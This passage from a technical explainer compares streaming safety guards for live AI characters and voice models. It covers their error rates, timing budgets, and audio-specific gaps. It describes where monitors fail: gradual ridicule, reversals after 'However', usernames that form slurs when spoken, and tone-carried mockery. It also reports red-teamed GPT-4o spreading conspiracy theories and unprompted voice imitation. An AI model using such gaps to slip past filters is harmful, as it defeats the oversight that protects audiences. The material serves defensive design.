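Averaging the labels of all replies that share a prefix keeps the target low for common openings such as "I", "The" and "This", because most replies that begin with them are harmless. Labelling every prefix of a harmful response "harmful" would be simpler, but the guard would learn to treat these openings as unsafe, since harmful responses begin with them too.

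The researchers also tried taking the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, so that one harmful continuation was enough to mark a prefix as dangerous. In the bus example, the highest score would already be 1 after "Let the crowd board first". With this method, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of unsafe replies by the end of the first unsafe sentence, against 92.6% with the average. But it also wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless replies that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.5%. With the lowest score, it stopped 82.5% of unsafe replies in time and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the harmless ones.

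The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. With Llama 3 8B alone, the guard stopped 93.8% of unsafe replies in time, and with Qwen2.5 7B alone only 85.9%. None of these models is the one playing the character on stage. A sarcastic character might regularly start with terrible advice and then mock it, and a guard trained on ordinary assistants' replies would probably overestimate the risk. An operator could reduce this problem by sampling continuations from the character's own model, using the character's instructions. Kavumba and colleagues scored the continuations with Qwen3Guard, so StreamGuard is likely to miss the same kinds of unsafe content that Qwen3Guard misses.

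Scoring every token is practical only if the guard can score tokens as fast as the model generates them. On an NVIDIA H100, a processor for data centres, the eight-billion-parameter StreamGuard took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while a generating model of the same size took 9.8 milliseconds per token. The smallest Llama version, with one billion parameters, took 3.2 milliseconds per decision.

### Waiting for the end of a clause

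The token scorers have to score text mid-phrase, when there may be little to judge. This is hard for people too. When the Qwen team tested how quickly its guard reacted, it had annotators mark the first unsafe sentence because they agreed too rarely on the exact token.

SentGuard checks the reply only when a chunk ends. If τ_i is the position of the i-th chunk ending and η is the threshold, it blocks when

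p(unsafe | x, y≤τ_i) ≥ η

A guard that scores chunks uses the same formula as one that scores tokens, but applies it at fewer positions. Yu and colleagues call the chunks sentences, but their software also cuts at commas, which helps explain why the average chunk is only about ten tokens long. It cuts at the periods in abbreviations and decimal numbers too, so "3.5" is split between two chunks.

SentGuard is a small language model that writes its verdict as text. Its instructions state that the reply may be incomplete and that the model should judge only the reply, not the user's question. It answers "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" and then adds structured evidence, such as the level of risk. "Uncertain" is for partial replies that contain warning signs but not enough evidence. Like Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, it counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

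Yu and colleagues trained the model first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete conversations and prefixes:

L = L_full + λ·L_sent

Training uses a λ of 4, which gives the prefixes more weight. For each unsafe response, an annotation identifies the first sentence with unsafe evidence. One safe example ends at the chunk just before that sentence, and another ends at a randomly chosen earlier chunk. Unsafe examples end at each of the three chunks that follow the last safe one, if the response is long enough, and the complete response is also an unsafe example. A safe response supplies two examples, one that stops early and one that is complete. The training data therefore contains many pairs of prefixes that differ by only a clause or two but have opposite labels.

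This recipe can go wrong if the annotation labels a whole sentence but the software splits it at the commas. The bus reply is one sentence with three chunks. If the annotation labels all of it unsafe, the prefix "Let the crowd board first," becomes an unsafe example, and the guard learns to flag a harmless opening.

Training on prefixes still helped substantially. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, a version trained only on complete responses detected 61% of unsafe replies within the first two chunks. Adding prefixes raised this to 89% and moved the average first detection from chunk 8.9 to chunk 2.6. So a guard trained only on complete text can flag too late as well as too readily, depending on the model and the threshold. Yu and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the version without prefixes, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more often overall.

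For the bus reply, SentGuard would probably label "Let the crowd board first" safe, "slip in by the back door," uncertain, and "and ride home without paying." unsafe. Because the program holds each chunk until SentGuard has checked it, the audience would hear only the first chunk in strict mode and the first two in loose mode.

### Using what a full-response guard already knows

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, question whether a streaming guard needs labels for prefixes. They argue that signs of risk must build up inside a guard that judges complete responses, because it reads each response token by token. Their method reads those signs directly from the guard, unlike methods that read the internal activity of the generating model.

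The tool they use is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could name, such as violence or private data. Fang and colleagues ran complete safe and unsafe samples through the guard and recorded how strongly each feature responded at its peak in each sample. They then gave each feature j a score:

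s_j = (mean on unsafe samples − mean on safe samples) / (spread on unsafe samples + spread on safe samples)

Spread is the standard deviation. A feature scores highly if it responds strongly and consistently to unsafe text and stays quiet otherwise. The method typically keeps the best 32 features. During streaming, the risk at token t is a weighted sum of their activity:

c_t = sum over the chosen features of s_j × (activity of feature j at token t)

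The program stops the reply when c_t exceeds a threshold. A developer can change what the guard looks for without retraining it, by using a new set of labelled responses to choose features. The method requires a suitable sparse autoencoder for the guard's underlying model, so it is "training-free", as Fang and colleagues call it, only if one has already been trained. They tested it mainly on the Qwen family.

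Fang and colleagues also compared when different guards act. Annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. NExT-Guard tended to act near that token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to act earlier, and Fang and colleagues attribute this to overreacting to isolated keywords. But Li and colleagues designed the Streaming Content Monitor to anticipate harm, so an early stop in a response that does turn harmful may be what they intended. That explanation fits Qwen3Guard-Stream less well, because its labelling process included a judge meant to prevent guesses about what comes next.

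### What the beginning of a reply cannot show

The bus reply could also have ended harmlessly: "Let the crowd board first, slip in by the back door, and tap your card on the reader." Many cities let passengers board at any door and pay this way. The table shows how the guards would treat both endings, using the same invented scores and assuming that the Streaming Content Monitor flags none of the new words.

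| Guard | "… and ride home without paying." | "… and tap your card on the reader." |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, k = 4 | Stops at "ride" | Lets it through, with three flags counted |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Stops after "paying" | Lets it through |
| StreamGuard | Stops at "in" | Stops at "in" |
| SentGuard, strict | Withholds everything from "slip" | Withholds everything from "slip" |
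| SentGuard, loose | Withholds the last clause | Lets it through |

The two replies are identical up to the word "and", so a guard that has only the text so far must treat them the same way. If a share p of the likely continuations is harmful, stopping is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and letting the whole reply run is a mistake with probability p. In the invented example, p is 11/16 after "door", so stopping there would be wrong about 31% of the time. Better training can make the guard's estimate of p more accurate, but the guard still can't determine which ending will follow.

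If the program holds back each clause until the guard has read it, SentGuard in loose mode handles both endings correctly, though the output is slightly delayed and a harmless remark about the back door gets through. Forecasting is most useful when the program sends each token immediately, because the guard then has to act before the harmful text appears. A program that already holds back each clause can wait for the evidence, provided that the first clauses do no harm by themselves.

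The words that show what a speaker means often come too late for a one-clause buffer. English usually puts "not" before the verb, which helps, but a speaker can also state an idea and then reject it, as in "Never buy a ticket on a Sunday. That's what my cousin told me, and he's been fined twice." The first sentence is bad advice until the second turns it into a quotation and a joke. Comedy depends on this kind of reversal, and so does a character who reads out a rude chat message to answer it. If the filter cuts the reply after "Sunday", it can make things worse, because the audience hears the bad advice without the joke that withdraws it.

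The opposite reversal, from harmless to harmful, is sometimes easier to predict. Li and colleagues describe a response that begins by condemning poaching, then continues with "However, for those who are determined", followed by instructions. Their monitor appears to treat "However" as a warning sign. Many harmless replies also contain the word, so it can't show on its own that a reply will turn harmful.

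Sensitive topics cause false alarms for the same reason. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, note that a guard may stop a reply at the word "overdose" even if the reply is about preventing one. They added a verifier to a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the guard flags a token, the verifier predicts what the rest of the reply will be about, then reasons about the text so far and the prediction together to reach its own verdict. The program stops the reply only if the guard and the verifier both find it unsafe. On four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests, the system wrongly refused 7.2% on average, compared with 28.7% without the verifier.

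The prediction may be wrong, and the reply continues while the verifier works. The verifier may generate up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict. At 160 tokens per second, that would take more than six seconds, during which a character speaking at 150 words a minute would say another 16 words. Most verdicts are presumably shorter, but even a harmful reply continues until the verdict arrives.

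Some harm has no single starting point. *ADTGuard* (2026) gives the example of a 236-token reply that suggests ways to ridicule someone in friendly-sounding language. The guard's risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated and first passed 0.5 at token 105, a formatting mark, after four suggestions had gone out. Each suggestion might have passed as harmless alone. To raise an alarm earlier, the guard would have had to treat one or two mild remarks as the start of a pattern, and it would then also stop many replies that contain one mild remark and nothing more.

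To test for this kind of overreaction, SingProbe's benchmark includes cases where a safe prefix has a safe continuation and the guard should flag nothing. A guard that flags everything early would do well on harmful replies but fail these cases.

A program can judge an unfinished sentence with certainty only when the rule concerns the wording itself. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter that enforces a narrow, fully specified text policy by holding back the chunk that would complete a forbidden pattern. It gives exactly the same results on streamed text as the same policy gives on buffered text. An operator could use such a filter for a list of phrases that a character must never say. Like any word list, it would miss paraphrases and ignore context.

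## How often are streaming guard models right?

In their developers' own tests, the best streaming guards catch more than 90% of harmful responses and wrongly stop between 2% and 15% of harmless ones. These figures depend heavily on which responses the developers chose to test and what they counted as a success. Even the lower false-alarm rates may be too high for an AI character that talks for hours.

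### Tests by the guards' developers

Li and colleagues tested the Streaming Content Monitor on a tenth of their own dataset that they had kept out of training. Its three sizes had macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it read 18% of a harmful response before stopping it. Harmful responses in this dataset average 416 words, so 18% is very roughly 75 words, or half a minute of speech.

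The test and training responses came from the same sources and were labelled the same way. Where the researchers generated harmful responses themselves, they labelled them by a majority vote of three existing moderation tools, including Llama Guard. Dropping responses with contradictory labels probably also removed some of the hardest cases. A high score therefore shows that the monitor learned to match this dataset's labels. Li and colleagues warn that it may miss kinds of harmful content that the training data doesn't cover.

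The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses mostly public benchmarks, and its scores are lower. On English responses, the largest streaming version averages an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads the complete response. The gap is about two points in Chinese and in a multilingual test. A guard trained on partial responses therefore loses little accuracy by judging text before it is complete.

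The team also measured whether the guard reacts at the right moment. In about 86% of 813 unsafe responses, its first flag fell inside the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Kavumba and colleagues, who reused these responses, note that the marked sentence is the first sentence of the response in 91% of them. A program that flagged the opening words of every response would therefore have scored higher than the guard. Because all 813 responses are unsafe, the test doesn't measure how often such a program would interrupt harmless ones.

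Reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before they answer, were harder for the guard. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of the 569 responses that included them. This matters less for a talking character, which normally speaks only its final answer.

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, both with eight billion parameters. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. The last column comes from XSTest, a separate benchmark whose harmless responses share much of their wording with harmful ones.

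| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The difference in on-time stops is about 22 of the 813 responses. Across six benchmarks of harmful and harmless responses, StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. StreamGuard's training data included examples from three of the six benchmarks, which might explain some of its lead. But its largest lead, 4.6 points, came on a benchmark that was not in its training data. Size made little difference to timing. A one-billion-parameter StreamGuard built on Google's Gemma 3 missed 3.5% of the 813 responses and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the harmless XSTest responses.

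### How much the guards catch in the first few words

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with seven other models, including two general-purpose ones, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They revealed each response one sentence at a time and had the model classify it at every step. As in their delay estimates, a "sentence" can end at a comma and averages about ten tokens. The first flag counted as a catch if the response was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe.

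The first four columns of figures come from WildGuardTest. The last gives the lowest and highest false-alarm rates across all five test sets.

| Guard | Caught within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 6 | False alarms | False alarms, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% | 4–15% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% | 4–15% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, full-response version | 64.1% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 7.9% | 5–45% |
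| Llama Guard 4 | 36.6% | 41.9% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 4–27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 39.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% | 7–29% |

GPT-5.5 caught little at first and stopped about one safe response in six. On BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF, two other public collections, it stopped 25% and 29% of the safe responses. It judged complete responses nearly as well as the specialised guards, with an average F1 of 86.1 compared with 88.7 for SentGuard, so its difficulty seems to be with partial text. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only a general request for a safe or unsafe verdict, so more careful instructions might improve its results.

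SentGuard's large lead in the first sentence is surprising, because ten tokens rarely contain much harm. But the guard also receives the user's question. Although it is instructed not to judge the question, a dangerous request followed by "Sure, here's how" is a strong clue that the reply is harmful. If SentGuard relies on that clue, it would probably be less effective when there is no such warning, as when a harmless question gets a harmful reply.

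Yu and colleagues also built one of the five test sets, StreamSafe, and trained SentGuard on other examples from it. Excluding StreamSafe hardly changes SentGuard's average catch rate. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences across all five sets, and 90.7% across the four that other researchers built. Its average false-alarm rate rises from 7.4% to 8.1% without StreamSafe. The other guards had more trouble with StreamSafe, which includes reasoning traces. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of its safe responses, while SentGuard's reported average implies that it flagged about 5%.

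### Independent comparisons

Researchers who were not promoting their own guards published two comparisons of guard models in 2026. Both tested the guards on complete text, so they measure how well guards recognise harm but not how early in a response they detect it.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised guards caught 93–96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general-purpose models. Specialised guards were typically about five times faster, which matters more in a live system than a point or two of accuracy. The researchers deliberately left out borderline cases. Their test of responses contains 1,000 clearly harmful exchanges and 300 clearly harmless ones, all written by a language model, and it omits hate speech. A guard that does well on this test could still misclassify what a sarcastic character says.

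*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful, and examined which kind of mistake each model made. Most of the items were prompts or statements rather than AI responses. Two general-purpose models had nearly equal F1 scores, but one produced about twice as many false alarms as the other and about half as many misses.

| Model | Macro F1 | False alarms | Misses |
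|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.863 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.853 | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B raised the most false alarms, flagging 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed the most harmful items, at 54%. The four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more when the harm fell outside their documented categories.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar trade-off, though it introduces a competing guard, LLaDA-Guard. On held-out benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard, Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's NemoGuard and WildGuard (an open guard released in 2024) all have F1 scores between 82.8 and 84.9. Llama Guard 3 and 4 have lower F1 scores but reach 94.8% and 93.2% accuracy on PHTest, a test of over-blocking. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard do substantially worse on PHTest than LLaDA-Guard.

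### Why scores change with the test set and the language

The people who label test sets follow different policies, and a guard scores well when its policy resembles theirs. WildGuard has an F1 of 89.4 on Aegis, a set of user prompts with strict labels, but only 72.1 on OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, where it flags too much. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that some developers block doubtful prompts, while others let them through and rely on the model to answer safely. The report finds less disagreement over responses, though some remains. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 87.5 on XSTest and 64.6 on Safe-RLHF in the same mode.

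Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the test sets share a name. On Safe-RLHF, Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2 in the Qwen team's report and 88.7 in the paper by Yu and colleagues, and the full-response Qwen3Guard scores 70.5 and 93.2 respectively. On BeaverTails, each guard's scores in the two papers are within about two points of each other. The two teams presumably labelled the Safe-RLHF examples differently or used a different proportion of harmful ones.

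Scores drop most outside English for older and smaller guards. On a multilingual benchmark of responses, WildGuard falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4 from 66.4 to 46.8. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream falls only from 76.6 in English to 73.0 in Japanese, its weakest language in strict mode, while the smallest falls from 76.1 to 67.8. Chinese and English make up nearly half of the training data for the full-response Qwen3Guard, and all languages outside the 13 most common together make up less than 6%. Its developers used machine translation to create examples in other languages, and these may contain little of the slang and wordplay that a live audience uses.

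Some gaps between a guard model's scores in different languages come from differences in policy rather than language ability. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 3 averages 73.6 on three sets of Chinese responses, two points below its average on the English versions. A fourth set, the team's own test of politically sensitive topics, lowers its Chinese average to 62.2 because the model scores only 28.0 on it. A developer outside China may not want a filter that enforces that political policy.

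### What a false-alarm rate means over a whole show

Suppose an AI streamer gives 240 responses an hour, one every 15 seconds, and all are harmless. At SentGuard's average false-alarm rate of 7.41%, the filter would wrongly stop about 18 of them every hour (240 × 0.0741).

| False-alarm rate | Wrongful stops per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 7.41% | 17.8 | 3.4 minutes |
| 1% | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
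| 0.1% | 0.24 | 4.2 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.024 | 42 hours |

Now suppose that a few of the responses are harmful. If a share π of responses is harmful, the guard catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

share of stops that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If one response in 1,000 is harmful and the guard catches 90% of harmful responses, the share of its stops that are correct depends on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 7.41%, only about 1.2% of stops (one in 83) are correct. At 0.1%, nearly half are. The guard is still useful in either case. In a three-hour show with 720 responses, the character would say something harmful 0.72 times on average without the guard. With it, a harmful response would get through about once in 14 shows.

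Eighteen wrongful stops an hour is probably too high for a speaking character, partly because its replies are short and need fewer checks. In 15 seconds, a character can say about 37 words, or five of SentGuard's ten-token chunks. The responses in the delay simulation averaged 16 chunks. If the 7.41% false-alarm rate were spread evenly over 16 independent checks, each check would have a rate of about 0.48%. A five-chunk reply would then have a 2.4% chance of a wrongful stop, or about six an hour. The reduction would be smaller if errors depend mostly on the topic, because the guard might then flag the first chunk.

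Real conversation should also be easier than the test sets, which contain many harmless responses that look dangerous. XSTest consists largely of such cases by design, and in the dataset of Li and colleagues, more than a third of the harmless responses answer a harmful prompt. Most of what a streamer says is about the game on screen or the people in the chat. In an invented example where only one reply in 20 touches on a sensitive subject, and the guard wrongly stops 7.41% of those and 0.1% of the rest, there would be 1.1 wrongful stops an hour instead of 18. A character known for dark humour would touch on sensitive subjects more often, especially if its viewers keep steering it towards taboo ones.

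For a continuous show, a reasonable target might be one wrongful stop every three hours. At 240 responses an hour, that is a false-alarm rate of 1 in 720, or about 0.14%. SentGuard's average on the test sets is roughly fifty times that. An operator could tolerate more false alarms if the filter replaced flagged sentences smoothly, and fewer if each one cut the character off mid-sentence.

Existing benchmarks are too small to show that a guard meets this target. If a guard raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With the 300 harmless exchanges in *BELLS-O*, even a perfect result would only rule out rates above 1%. Confirming a rate of 1 in 720 would take about 2,160 harmless replies without a false alarm, or three full shows in rehearsal.

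Raising the threshold until false alarms become rare can make a guard miss most of the harm. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests guards on specialised subjects and reports how much harm they catch when only 1% of harmless text triggers a false alarm. At that setting, two versions of Aegis-Guard, a seven-billion-parameter guard from 2024, caught 34% and 35% of harmful responses on average. Newer guards may do better, and specialised subjects are harder than small talk. But a 1% false-alarm rate is about seven times the target for the show.

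### AutoMod as a live filter

The AutoMod audit comes closer than benchmarks to showing how a filter performs in a working product, because Shukla and colleagues sent their messages through Twitch's live chat system. It measured what AutoMod, a widely used live filter, missed and blocked between December 2024 and January 2025. Its error rates don't carry over directly to guards for AI output, because the audit covered only hate speech in English, in the style of human chat.

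At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 41% of the hateful messages in a set that researchers had written to fool classifiers, but only 19% of those in a set of real posts that human annotators had unanimously judged offensive. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. Raising the strictness from the lowest active level to the highest increased the catch rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

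AutoMod also blocked 9% of the harmless messages in the set of real posts and 41% of those in the set designed to fool classifiers. About 73% of the false alarms in the second set contained profanity.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test this rule, researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless statements around them. AutoMod wrongly held back 89.5% of these statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. It held back a message saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely, but let through one calling for trans students to be put in a separate class. These rates don't apply to ordinary chat, because the test statements were written around sensitive phrases.

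The researchers also tested whether AutoMod considers the surrounding conversation. They sent 100 hateful messages by themselves, then sent them again mixed with 100 harmless ones. AutoMod blocked the same 35 both times, which suggests that it judges each message on its own. That would be a serious limitation for a character whose jokes depend on what someone else has just said.

Seven open language models, given Twitch's guidelines, did much better on the same kind of material. They caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod, and had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.79 against AutoMod's 0.34. Twitch has to screen an enormous volume of chat quickly and cheaply, which may explain why it used something simpler. For an AI streamer, the most worrying misses are those without profanity, because a model with safety training seldom uses slurs and its lapses are more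 likely to resemble the messages AutoMod let through.

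## What changes when the output is speech?

A developer of a cascaded voice system can use any of the release policies for text, because the system generates the text before the audio. A speech-to-speech model has no finished text to hold back. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide to the company's Realtime API for live voice models, explains that leaving out the text steps reduces the delay and gives the model more information about the speaker's tone.

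### When the transcript arrives

Speech-to-speech products can supply a transcript. OpenAI sends it in pieces while the model is producing the audio. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, Gemini 3.8 Live transcribes its speech only if the developer turns transcription on, so a developer who keeps the default settings has no text to check.

Amazon's Nova Sonic comes closer to a cascaded system. AWS's *Event flow sequence* lists a "speculative" transcript first, then the audio, then a final transcript. AWS's *使用双向 API 处理输出事件*, the Chinese edition of a guide to the model's output, explains that the speculative transcript previews what the model plans to say and the final one records what it actually said. A developer could hold the audio until a guard model has approved the preview. This would not catch any words the model changed while speaking, but comparing the two transcripts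 in rehearsal would show how often that happens.

The transcript of the user's speech is less dependable. OpenAI produces it with a separate speech recognition model that runs alongside the reply, so the text of a question may arrive after the answer has begun. Developers can screen questions first by turning off automatic replies and starting each reply from the application, but the user then waits longer. Even then, the transcript may differ from how the voice model interpreted the speech. These problems also affect output filters, because guards such as SentGuard evaluate a reply together with the question.

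Some newer models don't take turns. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026 as its default voice model for paying users, listens while it speaks and continually decides whether to keep speaking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). A filter that waits for the end of a turn would suit such a model poorly.

### A time budget for one spoken turn

GPT-4o answered spoken input in 320 milliseconds (ms) on average and 232 ms at best, which OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes as similar to human response time in conversation. To match that average, a cascaded system has about a third of a second to detect that the person has finished speaking, complete the transcription, generate the first chunk of the reply, check it and start the synthesiser.

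The table shows how much of the 320 ms remains after writing and checking the first chunk. It uses the ten-token chunk and 36 ms check from Yu and colleagues' estimate of SentGuard's delay.

| Speed of the text model | Writing the first chunk | Checking it | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 500 ms | 36 ms | None (216 ms over) |
| 40 tokens per second | 250 ms | 36 ms | 34 ms |
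| 80 tokens per second | 125 ms | 36 ms | 159 ms |
| 160 tokens per second | 62.5 ms | 36 ms | 221.5 ms |

Even the fastest model leaves little of the budget unused. If the system waits for 300 ms of silence before deciding the person has finished, it exceeds the budget at every speed in the table. The check takes only about a ninth of the 320 ms. At most of these speeds, a shorter first chunk would save more time than a faster guard. Cutting the first chunk to five tokens saves 125 ms at 40 tokens per second, but leaves very little text for the guard to check.

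A stock phrase can cover some of the wait. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), its GPT-Realtime-2 model, released in May 2026, can open with words such as "let me check that" while it works on a request. Those four words take 1.6 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. A cascaded system could play a recorded version and use the time to write and check a 25-token sentence, even at 20 tokens per second. This would sound natural on a customer service line, but a comic character's jokes would be less funny if the phrase came before each one.

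With a speech-to-speech model, the audio can start playing before the check is finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, works this way, checking the transcript every 100 characters and again at the end. *Building Voice Agents*, from OpenAI, explains that developers can change the interval or check only the complete text. The method relies on the model producing its reply faster than the audience hears it. OpenAI's models do this, according to ExOpenAI, a programming library that documents OpenAI's interface, and Amazon's do too, according to AWS.

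How much the listener hears before the filter's first verdict depends on how much faster the model generates text than the voice speaks it. A hundred characters is about 17 words, or 6.8 seconds of speech. The speeds below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes a 36 ms check, no network delay and playback that starts as soon as the model does.

| Speed of generation compared with speech | First 100 characters ready after | Words heard before the first verdict |
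|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.8 seconds | 17 |
| Twice as fast | 3.4 seconds | 9 |
| Four times as fast | 1.7 seconds | 4 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.7 seconds | 2 |

The filter is weakest at the start of a reply. If the model generates text at twice the speed of speech, the second check finishes after about 6.8 seconds, just as the listener reaches the words it covers, and later checks finish further ahead of the listener. A ten-word reply never reaches 100 characters, so it gets only the final check. At the same speed, that check finishes after two seconds, when the listener has heard half the reply. This arrangement gives the least protection to fast, short answers, which are what people want from a talking character.

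If text is generated at twice the speed of speech, checking every 25 characters instead of every 100 would reduce the exposure from about nine words to two. For a 15-second reply of 37 words, it would also require about nine checks instead of three, and the first check would cover only four words. Alternatively, the application could hold the sound until the first verdict. With 100-character checks, that would add 3.4 seconds of silence to the start of a long reply.

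### Stopping sound the model has already sent

A second problem is that a model can generate speech faster than it plays. Five seconds into a long reply, a model that works at twice the speed of speech has produced ten seconds of sound. The five unplayed seconds, about 12 words, may already be on the listener's device, in which case the listener will still hear them if a flag stops only the model.

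Who must remove that sound depends on the type of connection. WebRTC is a standard for live audio and video, often used in browsers, while WebSocket is a general-purpose channel for data.

| Product | Transcript of the reply | What removes unheard sound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime API over WebRTC | In pieces, as the model speaks | OpenAI's server |
| OpenAI Realtime API over WebSocket | In pieces, as the model speaks | The developer's application |
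| Gemini 3.8 Live | Only if the developer turns it on | The developer's application |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | A preview before the sound and a final version after it | The developer's application |

Google and Amazon say that when a user talks over the model, the server stops generating and notifies the application, which should then stop playback and clear any queued audio. A developer's own content filter has to trigger these steps itself. On Gemini, the application can interrupt generation by sending a completed text message, which could also tell the character to change the subject. OpenAI's toolkit automatically cuts off a reply that fails a check, but over WebSocket the application still has to stop playback itself.

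*Livekit interrupt logic*, a developer's post on LiveKit's forum, describes how clearing the queue can sound. The developer compared the audio Gemini sent with a recording of the call, and found that Gemini had sent speech well past the point where the caller interrupted. The caller never heard the rest, apparently because LiveKit had discarded it. But the agent also stopped abruptly at a stray "hello", and when this happened repeatedly, the conversation stuttered. A filter that raises false alarms could have much the same effect.

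On a livestream, clearing the queue helps only until the streaming software sends the sound to the platform. After that, the character's application can't recall it, so the check has to finish within the broadcast delay the operator has chosen.

After a cut, the transcript may not match what people heard. OpenAI's server can remove unplayed audio from the conversation, but the model lacks the information to align the transcript precisely with the audio. According to the Agents SDK documentation, an interrupted reply keeps no final transcript. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that the transcript still contained 5 to 10 seconds of speech the user never heard. A recording of the broadcast audio would be more reliable for investigating complaints about a live character.

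The character may also refer later to a blocked sentence if it stays in the conversation history, so a filter for a live show should probably remove flagged sentences from the history.

Consumer products can do more than stop the sound. During a GPT-Live conversation, OpenAI checks both the user's input and the model's output. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Text is useful when someone mentions self-harm, because a written phone number stays on the screen. OpenAI also runs classifiers on developers' Realtime API sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks its harmful-content rules. It could therefore cut off an AI streamer built on that API in the middle of a show, even if the operator's own filter had found nothing wrong.

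### What a transcript leaves out

All of these transcript filters check only words. Suppose the character tells the sleepless student, "Oh, you poor thing, another exam." The line is sympathetic if said warmly but mocking if said with a sneer or in an exaggerated imitation of the student's accent, and the transcript is identical in each case. A guard model that reads the surrounding conversation might infer which was meant, but it has no direct evidence of how the line was spoken.

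This matters more as voice models become more expressive. GPT-Realtime-2 can speak calmly, empathetically or cheerfully as the situation requires. Amazon designed Nova Sonic to adapt its speech to the tone and style of the person talking to it, and Google offers a similar feature for Gemini. This makes conversation more natural, but a hostile or flirtatious viewer may also lead the character to respond in the same tone without using any forbidden words.

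OpenAI judged that erotic or violent speech could be more evocative or harmful than the same content in text, and restricted it in GPT-4o. A moderation model read a transcript of the user's speech and blocked the output if the user had asked for such content. This can catch an explicit request, but it would miss a character that read out a weather forecast in a sexualised voice without being asked.

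Delivery might also make false statements more convincing. OpenAI's red teamers, people who tried to provoke failures before release, got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories. Some worried that an emotional or emphatic voice would make these more persuasive. In a separate study with more than 3,800 participants, OpenAI found that the model's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as recordings of people did, and conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. This is mildly reassuring, but the study compared the model with human speech, so it doesn't show whether hearing a false claim from the model is more persuasive than reading it.

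A transcript can reveal copyrighted lyrics that a model sings, but not a tune it hums. For GPT-4o, OpenAI adapted some of its text filters to audio conversations and added filters that detect and block music in the output. During the limited early release of the voice mode, it also instructed the model not to sing. A virtual performer whose act includes songs would have to drop them under that instruction.

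Viewers can also exploit the difference between spelling and sound. Someone might choose a username whose syllables look harmless but form a slur when the character reads them aloud. In a cascaded system, the text filter checks only the spelling. A developer could convert names into phonetic symbols and compare those with the pronunciations of banned words, or run speech recognition on the synthesised audio before playing it. The first method is probably quicker and should also catch deliberate misspellings. Both would sometimes block innocent names that sound like banned words.

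Transcription errors add misses and false alarms. "You can't take two" and "You can take two" differ by one faint consonant in many accents, but they mean opposite things to the student asking about sleeping pills. If the transcript has the wrong one, even a perfect text guard will misclassify the speech. Noise, music and overlapping voices make such errors more likely, and a gaming stream usually has all three.

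### Judging the sound itself

OpenAI built one filter for GPT-4o that checks the voice rather than the words. During testing, the model occasionally spoke in a voice like the user's without being asked to. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an example in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice similar to the user's.

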